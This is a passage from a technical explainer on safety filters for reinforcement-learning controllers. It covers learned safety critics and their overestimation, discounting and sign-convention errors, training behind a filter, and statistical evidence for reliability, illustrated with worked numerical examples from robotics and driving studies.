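where g is the margin function and s′ is the state that π's action leads to. The filter allows a proposed action if V is not negative in the state that follows, and otherwise hands control to π. For a car 40 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second, V is 40 − 50 = −10 if π brakes gently and 40 − 25 = +15 if π brakes fully. As before, a weaker π makes the filter more restrictive but not unsafe.

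This works even if π is an old copy of the task policy. Further training changes the task policy but not the stored copy, so V remains correct as long as the filter falls back on that copy. Overwriting the copy with the latest checkpoint would remove the guarantee.

Curi and colleagues built a probabilistic filter on the same principle. They give each state a penalty that is high when the state is unsafe, and train a backup policy by reinforcement learning to keep the total penalty low. They don't know the system's exact dynamics, so they work with a set of plausible models and assume the worst one. The filter considers only actions for which the backup policy's expected penalty stays under a limit, and chooses the one closest to the task policy's proposal.

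The task policy can be arbitrary here, as it can with a perfect filter. The guarantee requires a backup policy that lowers the expected cost from each step to the next, and a set of models that contains the true dynamics with high probability. Even then, the guarantee is only that the system will probably stay safe for a given number of steps.

### Training with the filter in the loop

When a policy trains behind a filter, the action it proposes can differ from the action the system carries out. An off-policy learner can store either action in its replay buffer. PPO has to store the proposed action, because its updates use the probability the policy gave to that action.

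Suppose the filter limits acceleration to 1, and the actor proposes 3. The filter reduces this to 1, which has a value of 10. If the learner stores the proposal, it records that 3 has a value of 10. This is correct as long as the filter stays the same. If the engineer later changes the filter, every overridden step in the buffer still describes the task under the old filter.

If the learner stores the executed action, it records that an acceleration of 1 is worth 10, which remains true even if the filter is later changed or removed. But the buffer never contains an acceleration above 1, so the critic has to extrapolate, and might value an acceleration of 3 at 14. The actor then moves towards 3, the filter reduces it to 1, and the buffer again records only the 1. The filter prevents the trial that would normally expose the mistake, so the mistake can last for the whole of training.

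The target needs the same care. The next action in it must be the filtered one:

y = r + γ · Q_target( s′, φ(s′, π(s′)) )

If the learner uses the raw proposal instead, the imaginary 14 enters the target and bootstrapping passes it on to earlier states.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, combined SAC with a filter in this way. They trained the critic on executed actions and penalised the actor when its proposals broke the filter's safety condition. They computed the penalty from that condition, so it didn't depend on the critic's estimates for unsafe actions. On two cart-pole balancing tasks, there were no violations, and returns matched or exceeded those of ordinary SAC. On two simulated walking tasks with speed limits, the filter often relaxed its condition because no available action met it, and it reduced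 violations only in some settings.

Storing the proposed action avoids the extrapolation but creates a problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The filter in the example turns 1.5, 3 and 8 into the same acceleration of 1, so all three have the same value. Suppose the best acceleration is 0.5, with a value of 12. An actor that proposes 0.9 can follow the critic's slope to 0.5, but if it proposes 3, the slope there is zero and gives no indication of which way to go.

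Markgraf and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that treats the filter as the last layer of the policy and passes gradients back through it. They proved that both have the same optimal values under mild assumptions. Aliasing affects them differently because the gradient in the blocked direction is exactly zero when the filter is inside the policy. When the filter is outside, the critic learns only approximately that the values are flat, so its errors leave some slope. In their experiments, aliasing did more harm with the filter inside the policy, but with a suitable remedy this version matched or outperformed the other across a range of tasks.

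The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, for example (a − 1)² when the filter reduces a to 1. Proposing 3 is then worth 10 − 4 = 6 and proposing 2 is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the actor has a gradient that leads back to the safe range. A constant penalty for every override would lower the value of all unsafe proposals equally, leaving the gradient between them at zero. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than constant ones.

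A filter that replaces the action outright causes a further difficulty at the edge of the safe range. Suppose proposals just inside the edge are worth 10, while those just outside are worth 6 because the fallback brakes hard. A network that varies smoothly may value both at about 8. It then overrates the proposals that trigger an override and underrates the safe ones next to them. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* names such jumps as a source of biased values and noisy gradients, and blends the two actions instead:

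executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · safe action

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. At λ = 0.8, a change in the proposal still has a fifth of its normal effect, so the actor continues to learn, but the variance of its random exploration falls to 4 per cent of its usual level. However, the filter also alters some actions that were already safe, so it is not a perfect filter and the third part of the separation theorem no longer applies.

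Training a policy behind a filter can also make it dependent on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested their drone policies with the filter on and off. The penalty in the table is a weight times the squared size of the correction.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
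| Filter, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy was among the best behind the filter but could barely fly without it. A small penalty does little to discourage poor actions where the filter will correct them anyway. With a weight of 10, the policy no longer depended on the filter on average, and its return behind the filter fell by about 3 points. But the standard deviation of the return was 50.0 without the filter and 14.0 with it, so some unfiltered flights still went badly. All the policies broke the limits when the filter was off, including those trained with the heaviest penalty.

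## What goes wrong when the filter's own critic is learned the same way?

The separation theorem assumes a perfect filter, but engineers can't compute one exactly for most robots. Many instead train a safety critic with the same algorithms they use for task policies, so it can make the same errors. When a safety critic overestimates, the filter allows actions that lead to failure, whereas overestimation in a task policy's critic may make the policy do its job badly.

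### The safety Bellman equation

An ordinary critic estimates a sum of rewards. A safety critic can instead estimate the smallest margin the system will have after an action. If a car passes three obstacles at distances of 5, 1 and 4 metres, its safety value is 1. In a deterministic system, this value satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = min( g(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

Here g(s′) is the margin in the state the action leads to. The second term is the smallest margin after that, under the best possible control. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. The monitor checks the value of the action the task policy proposes, and the fallback policy takes the action with the highest value.

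A learner can't use this equation as it stands. Suppose a parked car is 5 metres from the nearest obstacle and will stay there, so its true safety value is 5. The equation reduces to Q = min(5, Q), which also holds for Q = −3, so a critic that started at −3 would never improve. The equation is not a contraction, as Pandya and colleagues point out. They therefore train on a discounted version, which is one:

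y = (1 − γ) · g(s′) + γ · min( g(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) )

For the parked car, 5 is now the only solution. With γ = 0.99, a critic that starts at −3 gets a target of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−3) = −2.92, and each further backup closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to 5.

To adapt double DQN, an engineer changes only the target. The main network still chooses the next action, and the target network still values it:

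a* = the action with the highest Q(s′, a′)

y = (1 − γ) · g(s′) + γ · min( g(s′), Q_target(s′, a*) )

In SAC, the next action comes from an actor that learns to raise the safety critic's estimate, and this actor becomes the fallback policy. SAC normally adds a bonus for varied actions to its targets, but in a safety critic that bonus would shift the values, so zero would no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

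Pandya and colleagues faced a similar problem when they fine-tuned a small language model as a filter. They treated the model's score for each possible next token (a word or part of one) as that token's Q-value. Fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but the penalty would have changed the meaning of a negative score. They dropped it and let the filter choose only among tokens that were likely under the original model.

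They also trained a monitor without bootstrapping, a classifier that learned from 200,000 labelled examples to predict whether the next step would end in failure. Pairing it with a capable recovery policy did not substantially improve the success rate, because its warnings often came too late for recovery. This shows why the filter needs estimates that extend beyond the next step.

### A limit on overestimation

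The minimum in the target prevents one of the worst failures of ordinary critics. Since neither term can exceed its share of g(s′),

y ≤ (1 − γ) · g(s′) + γ · g(s′) = g(s′)

The target never exceeds the margin the system has just measured, however inflated the critic's estimates become. In the earlier two-state example of divergence, one weight w gave estimates of w and 2w. If the margin is 0 in both states, w = 1, and the learner again updates only state 1, then the target is γ · min(0, 2) = 0, so the update shrinks w instead of enlarging it.

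The minimum does not stop estimates from decreasing without bound. If w = −1, the target is 0.99 × (−2) = −1.98, as in the ordinary example, and each update again multiplies w by 1.098. A critic that diverges this way would rate everything as unsafe, so the filter would override every action. Engineers can prevent this by clipping targets at the lowest margin possible in the task.

The upper limit also ensures that an action leading straight to a crash has a negative target, because g(s′) is negative, whatever the critic's other errors. Targets can therefore be falsely safe only for actions that lead to failure later.

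The upper limit gives little protection for those actions. A car 10 metres from a wall may already be unable to stop. Its true safety value might be −0.1, but the limit allows any estimate up to 10.

### Why the maximum favours "safe"

The maximum over next actions produces the same upward bias as in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose a car is about to hit an obstacle and can steer left, steer right or go straight. All three actions are truly worth −0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.3 and +0.3. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, the highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.15 on average. Its expected value is therefore

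−0.1 + 0.15 = +0.05

The car is doomed, but the average value that enters the target is positive. Each estimate has a one-in-three chance of being above zero, so the chance that at least one of the three is above zero is 70 per cent. The opposite mistake is much rarer. If all three actions were truly worth +0.1, the car would look doomed only if all three estimates were negative, which happens about 4 per cent of the time.

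An error that is the same for every action doesn't change how a critic ranks actions, but it matters in a safety filter because the filter compares the critic's estimate with a fixed threshold. If the threshold is zero and every value is too high by 0.15, the fallback policy still picks the right action, but the monitor approves actions with true values as low as −0.15.

Bootstrapping adds to the excess here too. Suppose γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, and one step earlier the car also had three equally hopeless actions, with fresh errors of the same size. The average then rises from 0.05 to 0.20 at that step, and to 0.35 one step before it. The growth stops only when the estimates approach the margin. States well before the crash can therefore look safer than states just before it, even if the car is bound to crash from all of them.

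Double DQN reduces the excess but may not remove it. If the target network shares a fraction ρ of the main network's errors, the average in the example is +0.035 when ρ is 0.9 and −0.025 when ρ is 0.5. In SAC, the fallback actor causes the same bias by moving towards actions that the safety critic overrates.

Searching through more actions should make this bias worse, but it also makes the learner more likely to find a real escape. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) tested this trade-off in *Safe Score Matching*, using a safety critic that guides the training of a policy. Their learner estimates the best next value by comparing one action from the policy with several random variations of it. On a simulated drone, raising the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations, but the drone ended up further from its target. Finding better escapes seems to have mattered more than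 the extra bias on this task. The candidates were also close together, so they probably shared many errors, which would have kept the bias small.

### How discounting hides distant failures

Discounting also makes the critic more optimistic. Each backup mixes in some of the current margin, which is never lower than the smallest margin from that point on. In a deterministic system, the discounted value is therefore at least as high as the true value.

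Suppose a robot is carrying an open bag, and the margin is +1 until the bag spills and −1 afterwards. Once a spill is unavoidable, every action has a true value of −1. The last action before the spill gets the correct target of −1. The action before that gets (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ, and an action n steps before the last one gets

1 − 2γⁿ

This becomes positive when n is large enough.

| Discount factor γ | Steps before the fatal action at which the value turns positive |
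|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.995 | 139 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

The warning also comes later when the failure margin is less negative. If the margin after the spill were −0.1 instead of −1, the value at γ = 0.99 would stay positive until 10 steps before the fatal action. A margin that shrinks gradually as the failure approaches gives earlier warning.

Engineers therefore set γ close to 1 for safety critics. Oh and colleagues used 0.995 for the safety critic and 0.99 for the task policy. A higher γ lengthens the chain of bootstrapped estimates, as it did for Srinivasan and colleagues' critic. It also slows learning. At γ = 0.999, each backup would close only 0.1 per cent of the gap in the parked car's estimate.

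Random outcomes can also hide failures, because a critic learns the average of its targets. If an action leads to a state worth +1 nine times out of ten and to one worth −1 otherwise, the average is +0.8. The filter approves the action, even though the action ends in failure 10 per cent of the time.

### Which of two critics to use

Clipped double Q-learning reduces the upward bias by training two critics and using the lower estimate. Whether a safety critic should use the lower or the higher estimate depends on what its output means, and conventions differ. Srinivasan and colleagues' critic estimates the probability of failure. In *Safe Score Matching*, a positive value means a violation. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sign convention for a filter that protects people near a humanoid robot, and suggests ensembles of critics to improve its accuracy.

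| What the critic estimates | High values mean | The fallback policy looks for | The cautious choice from two critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest future margin | Safe | The highest value | The lower estimate |
| Worst future violation | Unsafe | The lowest value | The higher estimate |
| Probability of failure | Unsafe | The lowest value | The higher estimate |

Suppose an action has a true margin of −0.1, and two critics estimate it at +0.05 and −0.08. The lower estimate is negative, so a filter that uses it correctly rejects the action. If positive values mean a violation instead, the estimates become −0.05 and +0.08, and the filter must use the higher one to reject the action.

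If an engineer reverses the sign of the margin but reuses the target code from TD3 or SAC, the filter would take −0.05 and approve the action. If the two estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, this mistake moves the average estimate 0.56σ towards "safe" instead of 0.56σ away from it. The program would run normally, and the error might not show in its training curves.

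Clipping can't correct an error that both critics share, even when it shifts estimates toward caution. It also makes accurate estimates too cautious, so the filter overrides more harmless actions.

### False-safe errors in practice

Pandya and colleagues measured these errors in a simulated driving task. A car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. A language model reads a text description of the scene and chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Their filter is a fine-tuned model with about a billion weights.

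The test compared the monitor's decision on each proposed action with what happened when the action was allowed and the filter's own fallback policy then took control. The monitor approved 99 per cent of the actions from which the fallback policy recovered, but rejected only 56 per cent of those after which it failed (a true negative rate of 0.56).

The 44 per cent is the share of unsafe actions that were approved, not the share of approved actions that were unsafe. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe, and the monitor approves 44 of them along with 891 of the 900 safe ones, only 4.7 per cent of the approved actions are unsafe. Li and colleagues calculate this share of approvals for starting states and call it the false-safe rate. It depends on how often unsafe cases come up, so the same monitor can have a low false-safe rate under a careful task policy and a high one under a reckless policy.

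A filter can also achieve a high true negative rate by rejecting almost everything. When Pandya and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to act as a filter, without extra training, it had a true negative rate of 0.92 but approved only 2 per cent of the safe actions.

They conclude that their critic overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover. They don't trace this to maximisation bias, and the experiment can't separate that bias from other causes. The critic estimates what the best possible control could achieve, while the learned fallback policy may do worse. When the fallback policy steered the car for the whole journey, it failed in 18.8 per cent of runs. A similar policy with direct access to the car's position failed in 13.2 per cent, so some of the recoveries the critic predicted were probably possible but beyond the fallback policy's ability.

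Discounting is unlikely to be the cause, because the driving task used a different target. It required the car to reach the end of the track as well as avoid obstacles:

y = (1 − γ) · min( t(s′), g(s′) ) + γ · min( g(s′), max( t(s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ) )

Here t is the car's signed distance past the finish line, so it is negative until the car finishes. A car that has not yet finished therefore counts as failing in the first term, so discounting lowers the values in this version instead of raising them.

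Oh and colleagues' experiments give clearer evidence about the critic. They simulated a two-wheeled car in two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In Goal, the car must reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it earns more reward for driving quickly around a circle and must stay inside a wall. For each method, they trained SAC task policies with five seeds, using 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

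They compared two filters. Both used a fallback policy and a safety critic that they had trained in advance with an adapted form of SAC, but the filters checked actions differently:

- The value-based filter approved a proposal if the critic's estimate was above a threshold.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposal followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It approved the proposal if the car came almost to a standstill without a collision.

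The value-based filter let some violations through on both tasks, though fewer than plain SAC or CPO had. The rollout-based filter had none in any run. Since the two filters had the same kind of fallback policy, the difference suggests that the problem was the critic's estimates. The fallback policy could keep the car safe when it took over in time, but the value-based filter sometimes switched to it too late.

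### Actions the critic has seldom seen

A safety critic usually learns from the behaviour of its own fallback policy, but in use it has to judge a task policy that behaves quite differently. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes this gap for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. A cautious fallback policy might never grasp the bag. The replay buffer would then hold no examples of grasping, and the critic would have to extrapolate the safety of the actions the task policy needs most.

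The filter needlessly overrides an unfamiliar action if its critic underrates it, and approves the action if the critic overrates it. The learner may not correct either error during training, because the fallback policy seldom tries such actions.

To fix this, Nakamura and colleagues fill half of the buffer with steps from the fallback policy and half with steps from a task policy. They tested this by making the robot lift the bag diagonally, which always spilled the sweets without a filter. A filter whose critic had learned only from the fallback policy produced erratic movements and still spilled in 20 per cent of trials. The critic trained on mixed data gave smoother movements and fewer spills. The paper plots only ten trajectories for each method, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

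Their filter is especially exposed to false-safe errors because it searches for an acceptable action near the proposal. It can compare 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Suppose 200 unsafe candidates are closer to the proposal than any safe one, and the critic has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each. If the errors were independent, the critic would approve at least one of these unsafe candidates 87 per cent of the time, and the filter would carry out the closest one it approved. The critic makes many of the same errors on neighbouring actions, so the real figure would be lower, but the critic still has to be accurate for every candidate it compares.

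*FAITH* addresses the opposite gap, in which the buffer fills mainly with the task policy's actions after filtering, while the critic's targets depend on the fallback policy's next actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fallback policy take control in some training runs, and keep old steps from unsafe and nearly unsafe states in a large buffer. In simulation, their filter kept a 29-joint humanoid safe in 99.95 per cent of cases as it walked near a protected area, and the robot retained 97 per cent of its unfiltered return. The task policy had trained with the filter in place, which probably helped keep the loss of return small.

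Mixed data also has a drawback. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the task policy is available in advance and doesn't change while the critic trains. If an engineer later installs a different policy, its actions may again be unfamiliar to the critic, so a learned filter's accuracy depends on the policy it is used with.

The filter can also override the task policy needlessly. For steps taken by the task policy, Nakamura and colleagues compute the critic's training targets using the task policy's next action, not the fallback policy's. Suppose the robot safely slides the bag across the table, and the task policy then lifts it and spills the sweets. The critic may rate the slide as unsafe because of the spill, although a better next action would have prevented it.

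### Thresholds and margins

The simplest protection is to approve an action only if its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds for their value-based filter and chose 0.4 for Goal and 0.1 for Circle, which gave the best combination of high return and few violations. They measured the margin in metres, so these thresholds add roughly 40 and 10 centimetres of clearance. The best threshold differed by a factor of four between the two tasks, even though both used the same simulated car, and some violations remained on both.

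Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, relied more heavily on the threshold. Their critic sums safety rewards instead of tracking the smallest margin. Each safe step earns up to 1, with more for being further from danger, and entering an unsafe state at step t costs

1 / ( γᵗ(1 − γ) )

Dividing the failure penalty by γᵗ cancels the discount. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100 for a failure at step 0 and about 746 for one at step 200, and both equal 100 when discounted back to the start. The discounted rewards before a failure always total less than 100, so an episode that ends in failure has a negative value however late the failure comes. This removes the optimism that discounting causes, but the measured margin is no longer an upper limit on the targets, so maximisation bias can accumulate as it does in an ordinary critic.

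In theory, the right threshold for this critic is 0. Learned critics can err on the side of caution, and in a simple test with a moving point, every state the critic rated above 0 was in the true safe set. On a harder task, where a simulated car had to reach a goal on the far side of a forbidden circle, Sue and colleagues needed a much higher threshold and chose 67.38 after a search.

With that threshold, the filtered policy completed every test episode without a violation across ten seeds. Its average return was 7.1, compared with 46.4 for an unfiltered policy that was safe in under 2 per cent of episodes. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because the shortest route crossed the forbidden circle. The filtered policy still did better than the two other always-safe methods, which returned 2.8 and −2.1. Among the thresholds Sue and colleagues tried, higher ones tended to give more safety and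 a lower return.

The same filter also worked with policies that had been trained separately. There were no violations with DDPG, TD3 or random actions, but with PPO the share of safe episodes fell to 98.8 per cent. Sue and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in the actions. PPO may also have proposed actions unlike those the filter was trained on, although the filter evidently handles a wide range of actions, since there were no violations with random ones.

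They then tested the method on a soft silicone limb that bends when electric current heats its wires. The filter had to keep the bend within 30 degrees. Its critic had learned in a simulator whose predictions were typically off by about 15 degrees, half the permitted range. The limb stayed within the limit, but only with a threshold of 90, which Sue and colleagues describe as very conservative.

A threshold adds caution only if the critic's values fall gradually as danger approaches. A classifier trained on images that people have labelled "safe" or "failed" gives a margin that jumps abruptly between the two. The critic's values then jump too, so almost every action up to the edge of the safe set gets a similarly high value, and raising the threshold slightly changes little. Nakamura and colleagues trained a smoother margin from the same labels by penalising steep changes. On a simulated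 car, this cut the largest change in a single time step from 1.2 to 0.17 on average, and the classifier recognised failures just as accurately.

Li and colleagues show how large a threshold would have to be to guarantee safety. Suppose that high values mean safe and that the critic's error is at most ε for every state and action the filter checks. An estimate of at least ε then implies that the true value is not negative. With a threshold of 0, the filter could wrongly approve only actions whose true values lie between −ε and 0.

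As ε grows, the filter can reject more safe actions. Suppose the critic's error can be up to 3 metres in either direction, and the filter requires an estimated margin of 3 metres. If the critic is 3 metres too low, the filter rejects actions with a true margin of up to 6 metres. The car in the earlier example, which needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, would begin to brake between 25 and 31 metres from the obstacle, depending on the error.

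The threshold must cover the critic's largest error, not its average error. A critic that is usually accurate to 10 centimetres but occasionally wrong by 3 metres needs a 3-metre threshold everywhere. Li and colleagues don't establish a bound on their own critic's error, and they kept the threshold at 0 in their experiments. They explain that it is hard to know when a bound holds for a critic that learns from constantly changing data.

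### Checking by simulation, and the cost of overrides

A rollout check avoids most of these problems because it simulates what the fallback policy would do instead of relying on the critic's estimate. Maximisation bias and discounting therefore can't cause a simulated crash to be classified as safe. If the critic's errors have produced a poor fallback policy, the filter becomes more restrictive but remains safe.

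The check requires a simulation that closely matches the real system, and a model like the one of the silicone limb would make it unreliable. The system also needs a state in which it can remain safely. A standstill works for Oh and colleagues' car but not for an aeroplane in flight. The computer also has to simulate many steps before each action, up to 100 for the car, which could be too slow with a large model. In the bag-lifting task, where a large network predicts what the robot's cameras will see, simulating just one step for 30 candidate actions took Nakamura and colleagues 115 milliseconds.

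| Remedy | What it requires | Which harmless actions it may override |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned threshold | Test runs for each task | Those with estimates between 0 and the threshold |
| Margin sized to the critic's error | A bound on the largest error | Those with true margins up to twice the bound |
| Mixed training data | A task policy that resembles the one in use | Those that the task policy usually follows with a mistake |
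| Rollout check | An accurate simulator and a safe state to end in | Those from which the fallback policy can't reach that state in time |

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the rollout check did not reduce performance. Return on Goal was nearly the same with both filters, and return on Circle was significantly higher with the rollout-based filter. Oh and colleagues did not report how often each filter intervened, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

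How much an override costs also depends on the action that replaces the proposal. Nakamura and colleagues compared two filters with the same critic on the bag-lifting task, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. One switched to the fallback policy whenever the estimate fell below a threshold. The other looked for the closest action a that satisfied

Q(s, a) − ε ≥ α · ( Q(s, fallback action) − ε )

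With α = 0.85 and ε = 0.05, if the fallback action has a value of 0.45, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.39. This limits how much safety the robot can give up in a single step.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the fallback policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Closest acceptable action | 0% | 20% | 80% |

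Switching to the fallback policy prevented every spill but did not increase the number of successful lifts, because the fallback policy kept the bag safe by not lifting it. The robot stalled about as often as it had previously spilled. The other filter often guided the robot to a safer grasp, from which the task policy could complete the lift. From one starting position, the robot still stalled in 60 per cent of trials because the filter's corrections sometimes led it into situations that the task policy had not learned to handle.

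## What evidence would show that a policy and its filter can be relied on?

Evidence that a policy is reliable should include its worst episodes, a comparison of the critic's predictions with actual outcomes, and a count of failures over many independent tests. A high average return is not enough, because it can hide rare failures and covers only the states reached during testing. The filter also needs its own tests, since a careful task policy may never reach the states where the filter makes mistakes.

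### The worst episodes

Suppose one policy earns 990 in every episode. Another earns 1,000 in 99 episodes out of 100, but crashes in the remaining one and earns nothing. Both average 990. The interquartile range, a common measure of spread, is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and it is 0 for both. Neither measure distinguishes the policy that crashes from the one that doesn't.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) recommends also reporting the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. The steady policy averages 990 over its worst 5 of 100 episodes, while the other averages 800. In their single worst episodes, they score 990 and 0 respectively.

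CVaR can also describe training. Across runs, it is the average final score of the worst runs, which shows how poorly a policy can turn out with an unlucky seed. Within a run, Chan and colleagues apply CVaR to the drop from the best score so far. If the return reaches 900 and later falls to 300, the drop is 600. Such drops matter to anyone who plans to keep training a policy that already works.

One study compared five algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs per task, and tested each final policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the highest median performance during training, but their finished policies did relatively poorly on both the spread and the CVaR of returns. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, so consistent training did not guarantee a consistent policy.

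Thirty episodes are too few to say much about rare events, because the worst 5 per cent is only one or two episodes. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested each policy for 1,000 episodes, which puts 50 in the worst 5 per cent. Even a test of that length has a 37 per cent chance of missing a failure that occurs on average once in 1,000 episodes.

Bates and colleagues also show that the return may not reflect a failure at all. Their policies defend a simulated computer network, and the simulator computes the reward at the end of each step. If an attacker takes over a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward doesn't change. In one example, three machines were compromised during a step but only two were at the end. They therefore scored policies by the higher of the two counts. For a robot, the equivalent is to record the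 smallest margin in each episode alongside the return.

Tail-risk measures don't always change the conclusion. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranked algorithms for controlling a simulated epidemic with and without the measures from Chan and colleagues. The two rankings were very similar, and the same algorithm came first in both.

Limits on average cost have the same weakness as average returns. Li and colleagues point out that a policy can meet such a limit while individual runs still violate the safety condition.

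### Comparing a critic with what happens

An engineer can test a critic directly in a simulator:

1. Sample states, including many where the critic's estimate is close to the filter's threshold.
2. Record the critic's prediction for an action in each state.
3. Take the action, then let the policy that the critic is supposed to describe choose all the later ones. For a safety critic, this is usually the fallback policy.
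4. Compute the discounted return, or the smallest margin for a safety critic, and subtract it from the prediction.

If high values mean good outcomes, a positive difference means the critic was too optimistic. The comparison has to use the same quantity the critic learned. For example, SAC's critic normally includes the bonus for varied actions, so its values would look too high next to plain rewards even if they were perfect.

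The earlier measurements by van Hasselt and colleagues and by Fujimoto and colleagues compared averages over many states. A filter needs a finer comparison. The invented numbers below illustrate this for a safety critic that predicts a car's smallest margin in metres.

| Position of the car | Share of sampled states | Average prediction | Average result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from any obstacle | 70% | 12.0 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
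| At medium distance | 20% | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 |
| Near the edge of the safe set | 10% | +0.8 | −1.5 | +2.3 |

The average error is exactly zero because the critic's slight underestimates in the easy states cancel its overestimates near the edge. But near the edge, the critic typically predicts 80 centimetres of clearance for actions that crash the car. With a threshold of zero, the filter would approve these actions.

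If the fallback policy avoids failure in such a run, the action was safe, at least in the simulator and for the length of the run. If it fails, a better policy might still have succeeded, but the filter should reject the action because it has only this fallback policy to rely on.

### How many clean episodes are enough?

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of episodes, independently of one another. The chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when

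p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n episodes without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. For 300 episodes, this bound is 1 per cent. The confidence level describes the test, since a policy with a failure rate above 1 per cent would complete all 300 episodes without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time.

Lowering the bound to 0.01 per cent requires about 30,000 episodes without a failure, or three weeks of continuous testing if each episode lasts one minute. One failure in 300 episodes raises the bound to about 1.6 per cent, and the engineer would need 473 episodes in total, with no further failure, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

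The calculation assumes that the engineer chose the policy before the test. Picking the checkpoint with the best test record makes the failure rate look too low, just as it makes the return look too high. If 20 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will complete 300 episodes without a failure. The bound therefore holds only after the chosen checkpoint is retested.

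The episodes must also be independent. If 300 episodes come from 10 room layouts, with 30 in each, the engineer may learn little about an eleventh layout. If no failures occur in any of the 10, the engineer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that at most 26 per cent of layouts cause failures.

Small risks at each step also add up over an episode, as in the earlier example of Gaussian noise. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues explain in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* that if a filter keeps the system in a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, the guarantee over K steps is only (1 − δ)^K. A 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps therefore requires a δ of about 0.00001.

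Retraining the policy invalidates the bound, because the updated policy may act differently in the states that matter, and the old episodes do not include its behaviour. Retraining the filter's critic also invalidates the bound, as does replacing the task policy, since a learned filter's accuracy depends on the policy it filters.

A change of environment can matter just as much. Suppose the road was wet in 6 of the 300 clean episodes. Those 6 episodes only limit the failure rate on wet roads to at most 39 per cent. If the true rate were 30 per cent on wet roads and zero on dry ones, the overall rate in the test conditions would be 0.6 per cent, well within the bound from all 300 episodes. In a place where half of all trips are on wet roads, the same car would fail on 15 per cent of all trips.

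### Testing a filter with bad policies

A perfect filter works with any task policy, so an engineer can test a real filter by pairing it with deliberately poor policies. An untrained network, a checkpoint from a diverged run and a policy that always accelerates towards the nearest obstacle all propose unsafe actions that a good policy would rarely propose.

Random actions are a weaker test of a filter than they appear, because they tend to cancel out. A robot that steps left or right at random takes 100 steps on average to get 10 cells from its starting point, while one that always steps in the same direction takes 10. Sue and colleagues' filter, for example, had no violations under random actions but some under PPO.

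A harder test is to train a policy to defeat the filter. The filter stays active during training, and the policy earns more reward as the safety margin shrinks. This pushes it toward the gaps that a task policy might find by accident. The engineer should train several of these attackers with different seeds and algorithms, since an attacker can fail to learn and make an unsafe filter look safe.

If an attacker causes a failure that the filter should have prevented, the filter isn't perfect. If none does, the filter has withstood those attackers under the test conditions. The 3/n bound applies to each attacker separately and guarantees nothing about a more capable one. Even so, 300 clean episodes against a determined attacker are better evidence for a filter than 300 with a careful driver who never needed it.

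### Bounds on a learned safe set

Tests with task policies cover only the states those policies reach. Another approach is to sample directly from all the states that a learned value function classifies as safe, which are those with values above a threshold.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, use such samples to correct the threshold:

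1. Sample N states that the value function rates as safe, and run the fallback policy from each.
2. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest value predicted for a state that failed.
3. Draw N new states from above the new threshold and repeat until a whole batch has no failures.

If the predictions for three failed states were 0.3, 0.8 and 1.4, for example, the new threshold would be 1.4. When the process ends, at most a share ε of the remaining set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

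N ≥ (2/ε) · ( ln(1/β) + 1 )

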